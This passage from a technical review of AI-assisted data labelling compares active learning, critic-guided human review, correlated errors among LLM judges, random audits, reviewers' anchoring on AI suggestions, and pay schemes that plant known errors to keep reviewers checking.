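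That is a saving of 25%, which Zuniga and colleagues call modest. Because they added labels in fixed batches and averaged only three runs, the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The advantage disappeared as they added more labels, and performance levelled off near 0.66. The conditions suited active learning better than those on TikTok did. The program that created each fault also recorded the correct answer, so the labels contained no disagreement about meaning.

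The same choice between quantity and quality arises when people supply all the labels. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to allocate a budget of 12,000 human annotations. The table shows the average accuracy of three student models on two of the study's four tasks.

| Use of 12,000 annotations | Offensive language | Sentence inference |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 items, one label each | 81.5% | 58.7% |
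| 4,000 items, three labels each | 80.4% | 56.9% |
| 10,000 items, with two more labels on the 1,000 most suspect | 81.6% | 59.1% |

Labelling everything three times did worst on every task and with every student, because it left too few items to learn from. Targeted relabelling did only 0.1 and 0.4 points better than spending the whole budget on new items. When first labels are fairly accurate and new items are plentiful, finding and correcting errors may therefore be only slightly more useful than labelling new items.

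*ActiveLab* (2023) describes a method that can choose in each round between labelling a new item and relabelling an old one. Models trained with this method did at least as well as models trained by labelling only new items, whatever the annotators' error rate, and relabelling appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong. The three-step scheme changes this choice because AI labels are cheap enough to cover the whole dataset. Human labels can then confirm or correct the AI labels, and a team that wants more training data can collect more items for the AI annotator.

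### Combining the two methods

The simplest combination applies both tests in turn. *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* (2024) first separates probably correct labels from probably wrong ones. An active-learning rule then picks the suspect labels whose correction should help the student most. Experts relabel them, and the student trains again before the next round. In the animal photograph example, this method would rank the blurred fox first and the mislabelled cat below it, even if both labels were equally likely to be wrong. It therefore suits a team that cares more about training a good student than about having a clean dataset.

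*Next Generation Active Learning* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses active learning to choose the items but has AI models label them. Five small language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, label each chosen item several times. A separate classifier, trained on 50 human labels, combines the models' probabilities and the consistency of their answers into one label. The next table compares the classifier's accuracy with that of the models alone and of a simple vote.

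| Dataset | Best single model | Majority vote | Trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 83.5% | 82.5% | 88.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 95.0% | 94.2% | 95.4% |
| TREC (types of question) | 76.8% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| PubMed (medical abstracts) | 73.1% | 68.0% | 77.7% |

The vote did worse than the best single model on every dataset, because the weaker models could outvote it. The trained combination did best throughout. However, it needed more than the 50 human labels, because Qi and colleagues also validated it on sets of 452 to 29,672 labelled items.

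The student then acts as a rough critic. Before training on a new batch, it predicts a label for each item, and any AI label that differs from its prediction gets half the usual weight. This comparison separated reliable labels from unreliable ones better than entropy, margin or the consistency of the language models' answers. The student also learns to rule out classes that all five models rate as very unlikely, which improved its performance more than the reduced weights did. Qi and colleagues report results close to those of active learning with human labels, and slightly better on IMDB.

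Their method involves no human review after the start, but a team could add some by sending people the labels that differ from the student's predictions. This would need no extra calls to a critic. However, the student, like RLTHF's reward model, learns from the AI labels it is meant to check, so it may repeat their consistent mistakes.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DALL*, combine human review with rules that label many items at once. A user might write a rule that "agree with" signals support and that "not" before it signals opposition. The system applies the rules to the whole dataset, trains a student on the results, and offers three lists for review:

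- the 10% of items where the student is least certain
- the 10% where the rules conflict most
- every item that no rule covers

A language model suggests labels for these items and proposes new rules. Correcting a rule can fix hundreds of labels, whereas an ordinary review fixes one. Correcting rules helps only where errors follow a pattern that someone can state as a rule. Li and colleagues note that their rules can work poorly on implied meanings and on texts that require reasoning across sentences.

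In one study, 36 participants labelled 370 restaurant reviews and then a set of 10,000 tweets. On the tweets, those using DALL reached 85% accuracy faster than those using two older labelling tools. A second test, in which 18 of the participants labelled news articles, added the parts of DALL one at a time. Accuracy rose with the review lists, and rose again with the language model's suggestions. With only six people in each group, the sizes of these gains are uncertain. People without the lists had to browse the articles in sequence or choose for themselves, so the test doesn't show whether the lists were better than a random sample.

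### Conditions that favour each method

Whether to use machine labels at all depends mainly on the AI annotator's accuracy and the size of the dataset. How to choose the items that people see is a separate decision that depends mainly on the quality of the critic.

The earlier rule of thumb for scattered errors on yes-or-no tasks, which counts a machine label as (1 − 2η)² correct ones at an error rate of η, gives a rough answer to the first question. Suppose active learning makes B human labels worth a third more than B random ones, as it did for Zuniga and colleagues. Then machine labels with B random reviews are worth more than active learning if

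N/B > 1 + 1 / (3(1 − 2η)²)

| Annotator's error rate | Size of dataset needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 times the human budget |
| 20% | 1.9 times |
| 30% | 3.1 times |
| 40% | 9.3 times |
| 50% | No size is enough |

Most teams that consider AI labelling have far more items than they can review, so machine labels are usually worth having if the AI annotator is right at least 80% of the time. The irony dataset is a possible exception. GPT-4o mislabelled 34% of its tweets, and the dataset was only three times the size of the budget, when the formula gives a minimum of about four times. Active learning with human labels alone might have done better there, but Lin and colleagues did not run that baseline. Machine labels are more useful with a good critic and less useful when the annotator's errors are consistent.

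Consistent errors matter more as the human budget grows. In the earlier test on tumour images, they made machine labels harmful once there were enough human labels, and Mallen and Belrose similarly found cheap labels useless at their largest budget. With very few labels, active learning starts badly because a student model trained on only 30 examples estimates its own uncertainty poorly.

A critic that performs at chance is not worth using, but the AI labels may still be useful. The student's disagreement with those labels is then a reasonable substitute for the critic's score, provided the student has not memorised them.

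AI labels are usually more useful when a class is rare, because they can help people find examples. Suppose 100 of 10,000 X-rays show a certain condition. A random sample of 200 would contain two of them on average, too few for a student to learn from. If an AI annotator flags 200 X-rays and 80 of them show the condition, people who review those 200 will find all 80. The other 20 cases are harder to find. A critic may catch some, and a student trained on the 80 confirmed cases may be uncertain about others, so this is a good time to switch to active learning. On TikTok, labelling the whole pool with GPT-5.2 raised the F1 score for hostile comments, the smaller class, from 0.57–0.60 to 0.62–0.66 for three of the four students.

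Active learning with human labels is the better choice for tasks the AI annotator can't do, such as those that depend on private knowledge or on expert judgements that models can't reproduce, because the AI's labels add only noise. Li and colleagues' DALL paper cites work by Lu, Yao and colleagues (2023) in which small models trained by active learning soon overtook language models on specialist tasks. Current models are much stronger, but the *TASTE* results on research proposals show that they still fail at some judgements.

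A random audit of 100 to 200 items will usually show whether the AI annotator has any skill. If it has none, the audited items can serve as the starting set for active learning, so the human labels are not wasted.

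## Errors that the annotator and the critic share

A critic helps only where it judges an item better than the annotator did, and sometimes the same thing misleads both. An annotator comparing two chatbot answers may prefer the longer one even when the extra text is padding, and a critic with the same preference will confirm the choice. An annotator may label a photograph of a coyote "dog" because dogs are more familiar, and the critic may make the same mistake. In both cases the critic gives the wrong label a low error score, so no human reviews it.

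Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 items and gets 150 wrong, and the critic shares 50 of those errors. The critic flags 80 of the other 100 errors, along with 120 correct labels. After people review all 200 flagged labels, 70 errors remain: the 50 shared ones and 20 that the critic happened to miss.

A second critic of the same kind might catch some of those 20. If it finds four in five of them, as the first critic did with the original 100, it removes 16 errors and leaves 54. This is optimistic, because errors that one critic missed are probably harder than average. The second critic would also flag about 103 more correct labels if it raised false alarms at the same rate. Only 13% of the labels reviewed as a result would be wrong, compared with 9% of labels picked at random. Further critics of this kind could remove the last four unshared errors, but the 50 shared ones would stay.

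### When agreement is weak evidence

Several checks can agree on a wrong label if they share a bias, as *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) shows. JABER is a method for deciding whether to accept an existing label, have another judge inspect it, ask for a fresh label, send the item to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved. It tracks a joint belief about whether the label is right and whether a shared bias is at work.

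The chance that an inspection supports the label is

σ(w + d) if the label is right, and σ(−w + d) if it is wrong

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Here w measures how well the inspector can tell right labels from wrong ones, and d is the bias's push towards the existing label, which is 0 if no bias is at work. The next table uses w = 1 and d = 2, with a 70% chance at the start that the label is right and a separate 30% chance of bias.

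| Label | Shared bias | Starting belief | Chance of passing an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No | 49% | 73% |
| Right | Yes | 21% | 95% |
| Wrong | No | 21% | 27% |
| Wrong | Yes | 9% | 73% |

Suppose ten inspections produce seven passes and three fails. If we ignore bias and assume that right labels pass 73% of the time and wrong ones 27%, the probability that the label is right rises from 70% to 99%. But a wrong label with bias passes exactly as often as a right label without it, so more inspections can't separate the two. Under the joint belief, which allows for both, the probability levels off at about 84%.

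Yang and colleagues prove the general version. If a bias favours a wrong label and d is greater than w, a method that treats the inspections as independent becomes arbitrarily confident in that label as they accumulate. When d is exactly 2w, as in the table, the joint belief instead settles at

b(1 − ρ) / (b(1 − ρ) + (1 − b)ρ)

where b is the starting chance that the label is right and ρ is the starting chance of bias. When d is merely close to 2w, further inspections do help, but very slowly.

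A fresh label can help where another inspection can't, provided the bias affects it less. Suppose a judge answers the original question from scratch, again with w = 1 but with a push of only 0.5. Its answer will differ from a right label 27% of the time when there is no bias, and from a wrong label 62% of the time when there is bias. One disagreement lowers the confidence from 84% to 70%. If the bias were as strong relative to the judge's skill as it is for inspections, the fresh label would leave the same ambiguity. The theorem doesn't show that relabelling is generally less biased than inspection, so a team has to find out whether it is for its own task.

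### What JABER gained

Yang and colleagues first tested JABER on data simulated from their own model, with the model's settings known. They measured total cost, which included the price of each check and penalties for wrong or unresolved labels. When penalties for errors were heavy, keeping a joint belief about the label and the bias cut this cost by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking them separately, with savings ranging from 0.6% to 13.2%. Planning several checks ahead instead of one cut the cost by 10.05%, but by 3.40% when penalties for errors were lower.

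The effect on accuracy was larger. With heavy penalties, JABER accepted a wrong label in 4.5% to 9.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% to 17.4% for the method that ignored bias. With lighter penalties, JABER sometimes accepted more wrong labels than that method, because the penalties no longer justified extra checks.

They then tested it with real models on 40 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, after giving eight of the claims a wrong initial label. The models that inspected and relabelled each claim all read the same background account, which could be misleading. The arbitrator, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, searched for its own evidence without seeing the account.

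| Method | Wrong final labels | Average fee per claim (thousandths of a yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| JABER | 0 | 0.88 |
| Separate beliefs about label and bias | 0 | 0.91 |
| Planning one check ahead | 0 | 1.07 |
| Fresh label, then arbitration if it disagrees | 0 | 1.27 |
| Ignoring shared bias | 1 | 0.58 |
| Fresh label always replaces the old one | 1 | 0.67 |

A difference of one error in 40 could easily be luck. A version that used JABER's beliefs but fixed the order of checks in advance matched the full method. When the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels were lower, JABER cost 19% more than separate beliefs. The simple rule in the fourth row also made no errors, and its extra cost is a tiny fraction of a yuan per claim. Most teams would do better to copy that rule than to build the planner.

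The arbitrator's separate evidence mattered for the claim that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The claim is false, and its initial label was correctly "refuted". The background account gave the date as 22 September. An inspection and a fresh label both then favoured "supported", so relabelling replaced a right label with a wrong one. JABER estimated a 76% chance that the new label was right but still sent the claim to the arbitrator, which restored the original label.

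The starkest result comes from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of paired answers for testing AI judges. Follow-up judgements there supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong, so agreement gave almost no information about whether a label was correct.

### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far the errors of nine models from seven developers overlap. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the most common of its 100 human labels. Kohli marked each model right or wrong on every pair, then calculated the correlation between every two models' marks. The average was 0.39, where 0 means no link between their errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same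 sentence pairs.

A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%, while nine independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94%. All nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. With independent errors the figure would have been about 0.02%.

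Sentence pairs like these often divide people, so some of the "errors" are defensible minority answers. But the panel counted for only 2.7 votes even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and for 2.0 votes on the different task of choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Asking the models to reason in writing raised the correlation to 0.46. In the ACT experiments, written reasoning made critics better at finding errors, but it may also lead different models to the same wrong conclusion.

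Adding far more models changes little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on three tasks of this kind, each with 1,000 items and 100 human labels per item.

| Task | Independent votes | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 1.97 | 2.30 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.23 | 3.75 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (αNLI) | 2.00 | 3.44 |

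The second column uses right-or-wrong errors, as Kohli did. The last column compares the spread of the models' answers with the spread of human opinion. On the first task, the 32 models reproduced that spread about as accurately as 2.3 randomly chosen people would. By extrapolation, adding any number of similar models would raise that figure by less than 0.25. On 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 models was worth 1.68 votes, or 1.49 human labels.

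Language models also share errors with other types of judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares them with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at high effort, and passing cases from one type to the other helped little. The paper lists several possible causes that its data can't distinguish, including similar training, literal reading and unwritten conventions among the raters. If unwritten conventions are the cause, rewriting the instructions may fix more labels than changing the critic.

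### Choosing a different critic

Evidence is mixed on whether using a critic from another model family reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture. It also finds more correlation between more accurate models, so it may be hard to find a critic that is both strong and independent. Kohli found only a small family effect, with an average correlation of 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

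The 2025 paper measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, while Kohli measured whether models are wrong on the same items. Kohli's estimate of the family effect is rough because the panel had only two same-family pairs.

Correlations are easier to judge as numbers of labels. Take the 1,000 labels again, and suppose the task is yes-or-no and a second model would also get 15% of the items wrong. The expected number of items that both get wrong is

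1,000 × (0.15² + φ × 0.15 × 0.85)

This gives 78 shared errors at a correlation of 0.44, 72 at 0.39, and about 22 if the errors were independent. If these correlations carried over to the task, switching to a critic from another model family would expose about six more errors. That fits the small gains from cross-criticism on most of the ACT datasets.

Accuracy alone may also be a poor way to choose a critic. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with models that ranked 15th or lower out of 32 for accuracy. The best swaps raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains on new data would probably be smaller. The equivalent for a single critic is to pick the model that catches the largest share of the annotator's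 known errors, which takes more human labels than ranking models by accuracy.

*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) proposes discounting the votes of judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This stops several near-copies from outvoting a more independent judge, but it can't help on an item that every judge gets wrong. The more stable weighting methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even when they could set the weights using the correct answers.

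### Relabelling without seeing the first label

In blind relabelling, a second model labels each item without seeing the first label, and people review the disagreements. This prevents the second model from just accepting the first label, but a padded answer or a dog-like coyote can still mislead it. Kohli's experiment in effect tested blind relabelling, since no model saw another's answer. Even so, the correlation was 0.39, and 9.1% of unanimous labels were wrong.

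Changing the layout isn't enough either. When Li, Yu and Li reordered the answer options, the models changed some of their labels. But in 86 of 91 comparisons, the new labels were still more closely linked to the other models' errors than random changes would have been. Giving the arbitrator different evidence did work in the FEVER test. A critic that can look up a source or measure something in the image is more likely to avoid the annotator's mistake than one that sees the same item in a new format.

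On LLMJudge, a set of relevance ratings, follow-up judgements supported right labels 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so they were useful for finding errors. But the replacement labels were wrong more often than the labels they would have replaced, so a person should decide when the two differ.

### Random audits of unflagged labels

Only a check that doesn't use the error scores can show how many errors the critic has missed. In the running example, people have reviewed 200 labels, and 70 of the other 800 are wrong. A random audit of 100 of those 800 finds about nine errors. That gives an estimate of 72 errors among the 800, with a 95% confidence interval from about 40 to 125. This is enough to show that the critic is missing many errors, but not to estimate the number precisely.

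If the budget is fixed at 200 reviews, the audit takes reviews away from flagged labels, 40% of which are wrong. If 100 reviews move to the audit, they catch nine errors instead of 40, and about 101 errors remain in the data instead of 70.

| Audit size | Errors found | Typical error in the estimate of 70 | Extra errors left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | ±50 | 6 |
| 50 | 4 | ±31 | 16 |
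| 100 | 9 | ±21 | 31 |

The last column assumes that people would have reviewed the flagged labels in random order. Its figures would be lower if they skipped the labels with the lowest error scores. An audit of 20 labels uses little of the budget, but about 16% of the time it would find no errors and make the critic look perfect. As a rule of thumb, an audit of n labels that finds no errors is still consistent with a true error rate of up to 3/n. A clean audit of 100 labels therefore rules out rates above about 3%, or 24 errors in 800.

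The size needed for a margin of error m is roughly

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected error rate among unflagged labels. For a rate of 8.75% and a margin of ±3 percentage points, n is about 340. That is more than the whole budget here, but the formula doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, except that small datasets need somewhat fewer. With 50,000 items in the same proportions and 10,000 reviews, an audit of 340 would use 3.4% of the budget and add about 106 errors to the 3,500 that would remain anyway. Audits are expensive for small datasets and cheap for large ones.

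The errors found in the audit can be more useful than the estimate. About six of the nine errors would be shared, and someone reading them might notice that most favour a padded answer. Suppose 120 of the 800 unreviewed labels favour a much longer answer, and all 50 shared errors are among them. The audit would already have covered about 15 of these 120 labels. Reviewing the other 105 would find about 44 errors, a slightly better rate than on the critic's original list. Together, the audit and this targeted review would take 205 reviews and cut the remaining errors from 70 to about 18, whereas the second critic left at least 54. This works only if the errors have a visible cause that a program can search for.

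Netflix runs a similar weekly audit. The company uses AI to write short explanations of its recommendations, such as a comparison with a film the viewer has watched, and an AI judge passes or rejects each one. In the experiments described in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the judge assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and at least three people re-rated each of about 300 of them. The sample included explanations that the judge had passed at once, passed after revision or rejected, and it favoured newer titles. An overall error rate would therefore have to weight each group by its true size.

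Netflix's rule raises an alert if the AI judge's score, measured against the raters' majority, is more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. No alert occurred in a five-week test, but the rule is lenient when raters' scores differ. If three raters scored 85%, 90% and 95%, the judge could fall to 80% without triggering it. When raters read the explanations, they repeatedly found problems that the scores did not reflect, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Some explanations met every criterion and were still confusing. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts rewrite the guidelines that both the raters and the AI judge follow.

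## Human reviewers' own errors

People make labelling mistakes too, but most tests of critic-guided review leave them out. When a rule sends an item to "human review", the test program looks up the label stored in the benchmark and treats it as true. Lin and colleagues do this on all their datasets, assuming that human labels are right for "most if not all" items. The tests of LARA, confidence-driven inference and the rule for counting research grants also reuse stored labels. In the RLTHF experiments, Xu and colleagues use human labels that a reward model has altered.

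A stored label doesn't change with the item's difficulty or with what a reviewer would have seen on the screen, so these tests can't show how often people err on flagged items, whether the AI's label sways them, or whether they check it at all. If the stored label is wrong and the AI's label is right, the simulated review introduces an error that the test counts as a correction.

### When a review helps

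Suppose a label has two possible values and a chance ε of being wrong. A reviewer picks the wrong value with probability r, and the reviewer's choice replaces the machine's. The expected number of errors on the item is ε before the review and r afterwards, so the review removes

ε − r

errors on average. It helps only if r is below ε. This is the earlier cost rule, ε > c/L + r, for a review that costs nothing.

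If a flagged label has a 40% chance of being wrong and the reviewer errs on 25% of flagged items, each review removes 0.15 errors on average, compared with 0.40 for a perfect reviewer. The reviewer corrects a wrong label in 30% of reviews (0.40 × 0.75) but changes a right one to a wrong one in 15% (0.60 × 0.25).

The net gain from reviewing a list is the number of errors on it minus r times the number of reviews, where r is the reviewers' error rate. On the yes-or-no radiology questions of VQA-RAD, GPT-4o's list of 283 labels contained 160 errors. Reviewers who erred on 25% of the 283 labels would remove a net 89 errors, and accuracy would reach about 79% instead of the published 87%. On a random list of the same length, with 85 errors, the same reviewers would remove a net of only 14. A good critic therefore matters even more when reviewers are fallible, unless its list is much harder for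 them than a random one.

Reviewers' errors matter more in random audits of unflagged labels, because most of those labels are right. In the earlier example, 8.75% of the unflagged labels were wrong. Reviewers who err on 10% of yes-or-no items would disagree with 17% of the labels, so the audit would nearly double the apparent error rate. The machine would be wrong in only 46% of those disagreements. If a second reviewer independently disagreed with the label too, the chance that the machine was wrong would rise to 89%. A team should therefore get a second opinion before changing a label that the critic did not flag.

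### Why flagged items are hard for people

A critic often flags a label because the photograph is blurred, the wording is ambiguous or some context is missing, which also makes the item harder for a person. Xu and colleagues noticed that mistakes in the original human labels of their preference data were mixed in with the hard items that RLTHF selects for review, so wrong human labels were likely to spread through later rounds. RLTHF also repeats human labels, which gives a reviewer's mistake four times the weight of a machine's. Xu and colleagues argue that people would make fewer mistakes if they had fewer items to label. A smaller workload may reduce fatigue, but the remaining items would still be the hard ones.

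Some flagged items are easy, such as a sharp photograph of a cat labelled "dog". A team therefore needs to measure r on its own flagged items, because reviewers will usually be more accurate on a random sample. One cheap way is to have two people label the same flagged items separately. If each errs independently on a share r of yes-or-no items, they will disagree on 2r(1 − r) of them. Disagreement on 37.5% of the items suggests that each person errs on about 25%. The true figure is higher if the same features mislead both people.

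### Seeing the AI's label first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on how anchoring affects labelling, with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. The workers read excerpts from community conversations and chose every theme that applied, such as "family and friends" as a reason to get vaccinated. In the main set, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from New York, choosing from 20 themes. One group worked without help. The others saw an AI model's suggestions as plain text, as text that said they came from AI, or as highlighted answers.

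| Conversations | Suggestions | Average seconds per annotation |
|---|---|---|
| New York | None | 54 |
| New York | GPT-4, plain text | 78 |
| New York | GPT-4, text disclosing AI | 79 |
| New York | GPT-4, highlighted answers | 66 |
| New York | Llama 3.1, plain text | 91 |
| Boston | None | 72 |
| Boston | GPT-4, plain text | 84 |

The groups given suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain why they took longer. The results showed no sign of the expected speed-up, although most of these groups reported more confidence in their answers.

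GPT-4's suggestions changed the labels a great deal. A majority of the five workers chose 40% of the suggested themes when working without help, and 81% to 87% when the suggestions were on screen. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI did not remove the effect. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19, so a researcher using the labels made with suggestions would have concluded that this motive was fairly common rather than rare.

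The experiment shows that labels made with a model's suggestions are unsuitable for measuring that model. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its answers. The experiment can't show how many of the changed labels were worse, because the task has no answer key and people agreed with each other only moderately without help. Some suggestions may have reminded workers of themes they had overlooked.

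The same problem affects random audits. If reviewers accept 60% of the wrong labels they see and make no other mistakes, a true error rate of 8.75% will look like 3.5%. The correction formula for rates and averages would then remove only 40% of the bias from the AI labels, because its proof assumes that the human labels are correct.

Anchoring does less damage when the aim is only to repair labels, because anchored reviewers also overturn fewer correct ones. Suppose they accept 60% of wrong labels but overturn 5% of correct ones. If a label has a 40% chance of being wrong, their review removes a net 0.13 errors on average, close to the 0.15 removed by the reviewer who errs 25% of the time on both wrong and correct labels.

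AI suggestions can save time on other kinds of work. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts extracted details of events from news reports. They adopted 60% of the details an AI had extracted, and their extraction time fell by 25%. Finding and copying a detail takes longer than ticking a theme, so a good suggestion saves more effort. Experts may also resist bad suggestions better than crowdworkers do, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish that.

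### Blind labels, conflicting answers and critics' reasons

In blind labelling, the reviewer doesn't see the AI's label, and a program compares the two answers afterwards. The unassisted group in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues worked this way and was no slower than the others. Blind labelling prevents anchoring on the AI's answer but not ordinary mistakes, so a team may want a second person to decide the items where the reviewer and the AI disagree.

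That second opinion is worthwhile only if it removes more errors than a first review of another label would. If reviewers each err 25% of the time, the first reviewer will disagree with the label that has a 40% chance of error 45% of the time. Having a second person decide those cases lowers the remaining chance of error from 25% to about 21%, which removes 0.083 errors per extra review. A first review of another label removes more than that if the label's chance of error is above 33%. Second opinions should therefore wait until no unreviewed label is above that level.

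Another option is to show the reviewer two conflicting answers. In Double Triangle Annotation, Yi has two AI models read each field of a historical directory. Where the readings differ, a person sees both of them along with the page. Two such teams work separately, and a final reviewer settles the differences between them. Yi measured the results on one page with about 380 fields.

| Person | Fields to correct | Word error rate before | Word error rate after |
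|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 70 | 8.7% and 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Second reviewer | 100 | 6.9% and 14.1% | 0.8% |
| Final reviewer | 16 | 3.0% and 0.8% | 0.3% |

The first reviewer accidentally left every field of one entry blank, and comparison with the second team's answers revealed the mistake. But the final reviewer then accepted the second team's "Douville" for that entry, although the printed name was "Douvillé", with a faint accent. In another entry, a hyphen at a line break made "Taibout" hard to read. One model read it as "Taitbout" and the other as "Taihout", and the second reviewer chose "Taitbout". Reviewers can therefore still choose a wrong answer when two answers conflict and both are wrong, so the form should make it easy to type a third.

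Yi argues that conflicting answers reduce anchoring because reviewers have no single suggestion to accept. This is plausible, but the test had no comparison group that saw only one answer. The final reviewer was also the second reviewer, so the last check was not fully independent.

The critic's reasons are a third thing a reviewer could see. Critics that reason in writing already produce them, so displaying them takes almost no extra work, but Lin and colleagues did not test this with reviewers. They cite *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), an early experiment on a related task, in which Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including in summaries that other people had written to be misleading. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes a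 later test on computer code, in which the critic sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones.

Those results are encouraging for finding flaws, but label reviewers must also recognise correct labels. About half the labels on GPT-4o's CIFAR10 review list were correct, and for those the critic would tend to give reasons for changing a correct label. A reviewer might then anchor on the critic instead of the annotator. A team can test this by showing reviewers the critic's reasons for a random half of the flagged items, then comparing how many wrong labels they correct and how many correct labels they make wrong in each half. Asking for a blind label before showing the reasons would also preserve the reviewer's first judgement.

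### Paying people to check

Even a skilled reviewer may stop checking if the AI is nearly always right. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse this with a model of a worker who sees the AI's label and decides how much effort to spend on it. If the AI errs with probability p and the worker catches a share q of its errors, the final label is right with probability

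1 − p(1 − q)

When the AI's error rate p is 1%, a worker who accepts every label is right 99% of the time, and perfect checking adds only one percentage point, so pay based on accuracy gives workers almost no reason to check. Yin and colleagues prove that with a fixed reward per correct label, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, even if the team pays the reward only on labels it spot-checks. They also prove that under any other scheme based only on accuracy, including bonuses for agreeing with other workers, the required pay rises without limit as p approaches zero.

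One remedy is to replace the AI's label with a known wrong one on a random share ρ of items and pay the worker a bonus b for each planted error they correct. The reward for checking then depends on ρ and b instead of on how often the AI errs.

Suppose that catching a share q of errors takes effort worth 5q² cents per item to the worker. If the team pays R cents per correct label and a share p of labels are wrong, checking earns the worker an extra Rpq cents per item on average, so the worker chooses the q at which Rp = 10q. If the team instead plants errors on a share ρ of items and pays a bonus of b cents for each one caught, the condition is ρb = 10q. To get q to 80% with errors planted on 10% of items, the team has to set the bonus at 80 cents. The worker earns it on 8% of items, which averages 6.4 cents per review.

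| AI labels that are wrong | Pay needed per correct label | Average bonus with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 cents | 6.4 cents |
| 6% | $1.33 | 6.4 cents |
| 1% | $8.00 | 6.4 cents |

The first two rows roughly match the reviewed and unreviewed labels on CIFAR10. A critic concentrates errors in the items it flags, which makes checking them more worthwhile, so the incentive problem is mild on flagged items and much worse in a random audit. Mixing the audit items with the flagged ones, without marking which is which, would help keep reviewers alert to both.

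Planted errors leave less money for reviewing real items because the team has to pay bonuses and also pay for reviews of items whose answers it already knows. For the effort costs above and a fixed share of planted errors, Yin and colleagues find that the best plan spends as much on bonuses as on base pay. With base pay of 6.4 cents, $128 then buys 1,000 reviews, of which 900 cover real items. Without bonuses, the same money would buy 2,000 reviews, but the worker in the model would have no reason to check any of the items. The $128 doesn't include the cost of preparing the planted labels.

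In simulations with survey and protein data, the method needed about 80% and 70% less money, respectively, than its competitors for equally precise estimates. Every annotator was simulated, and much of the saving follows from the assumption that annotators respond only to money. Real reviewers may also care about the work or about keeping their jobs. The method still beat its competitors when the simulated annotators put in only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort.

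The model also assumes that workers never change a correct label, which leaves a loophole in yes-or-no tasks. A worker could flip every label without looking and collect every bonus. A team can prevent this by including items whose AI labels it knows are correct and withholding bonuses from anyone who changes too many of them.

The planted errors must not be easy to recognise, or reviewers will check only those. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's labels in plausible ways or reusing real AI mistakes that people have corrected. An early batch of critic-guided reviews would supply plenty of real mistakes, though only of the kinds the critic can find. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch also gives the team an estimate of q. The team has to restore the correct labels on all the planted items before training or analysis.

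### Items with no single right answer

Informed people can disagree about an item without anyone having made a mistake. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, distinguish this plausible variation from annotation error and note that both can occur in the same dataset. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments, but the distinction shows a weakness in error scores. If 60% of careful readers find a comment hateful and 40% don't, a critic may flag either label as wrong. Whether a review then confirms the label or replaces it with another defensible one depends on the reviewer.

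If reviewers split 60/40 on a comment and the benchmark takes the majority view as the truth, a single reviewer will be marked wrong 40% of the time, however carefully they read. Adding reviewers is much better at correcting slips than at producing a single answer when opinion is divided. A majority of five will still land on the minority view of this comment 32% of the time, but on a clear item where each person slips 10% of the time, it will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

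Recording all the judgements avoids forcing that answer. The label becomes a share, such as 0.6 hateful, and the student's loss becomes

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

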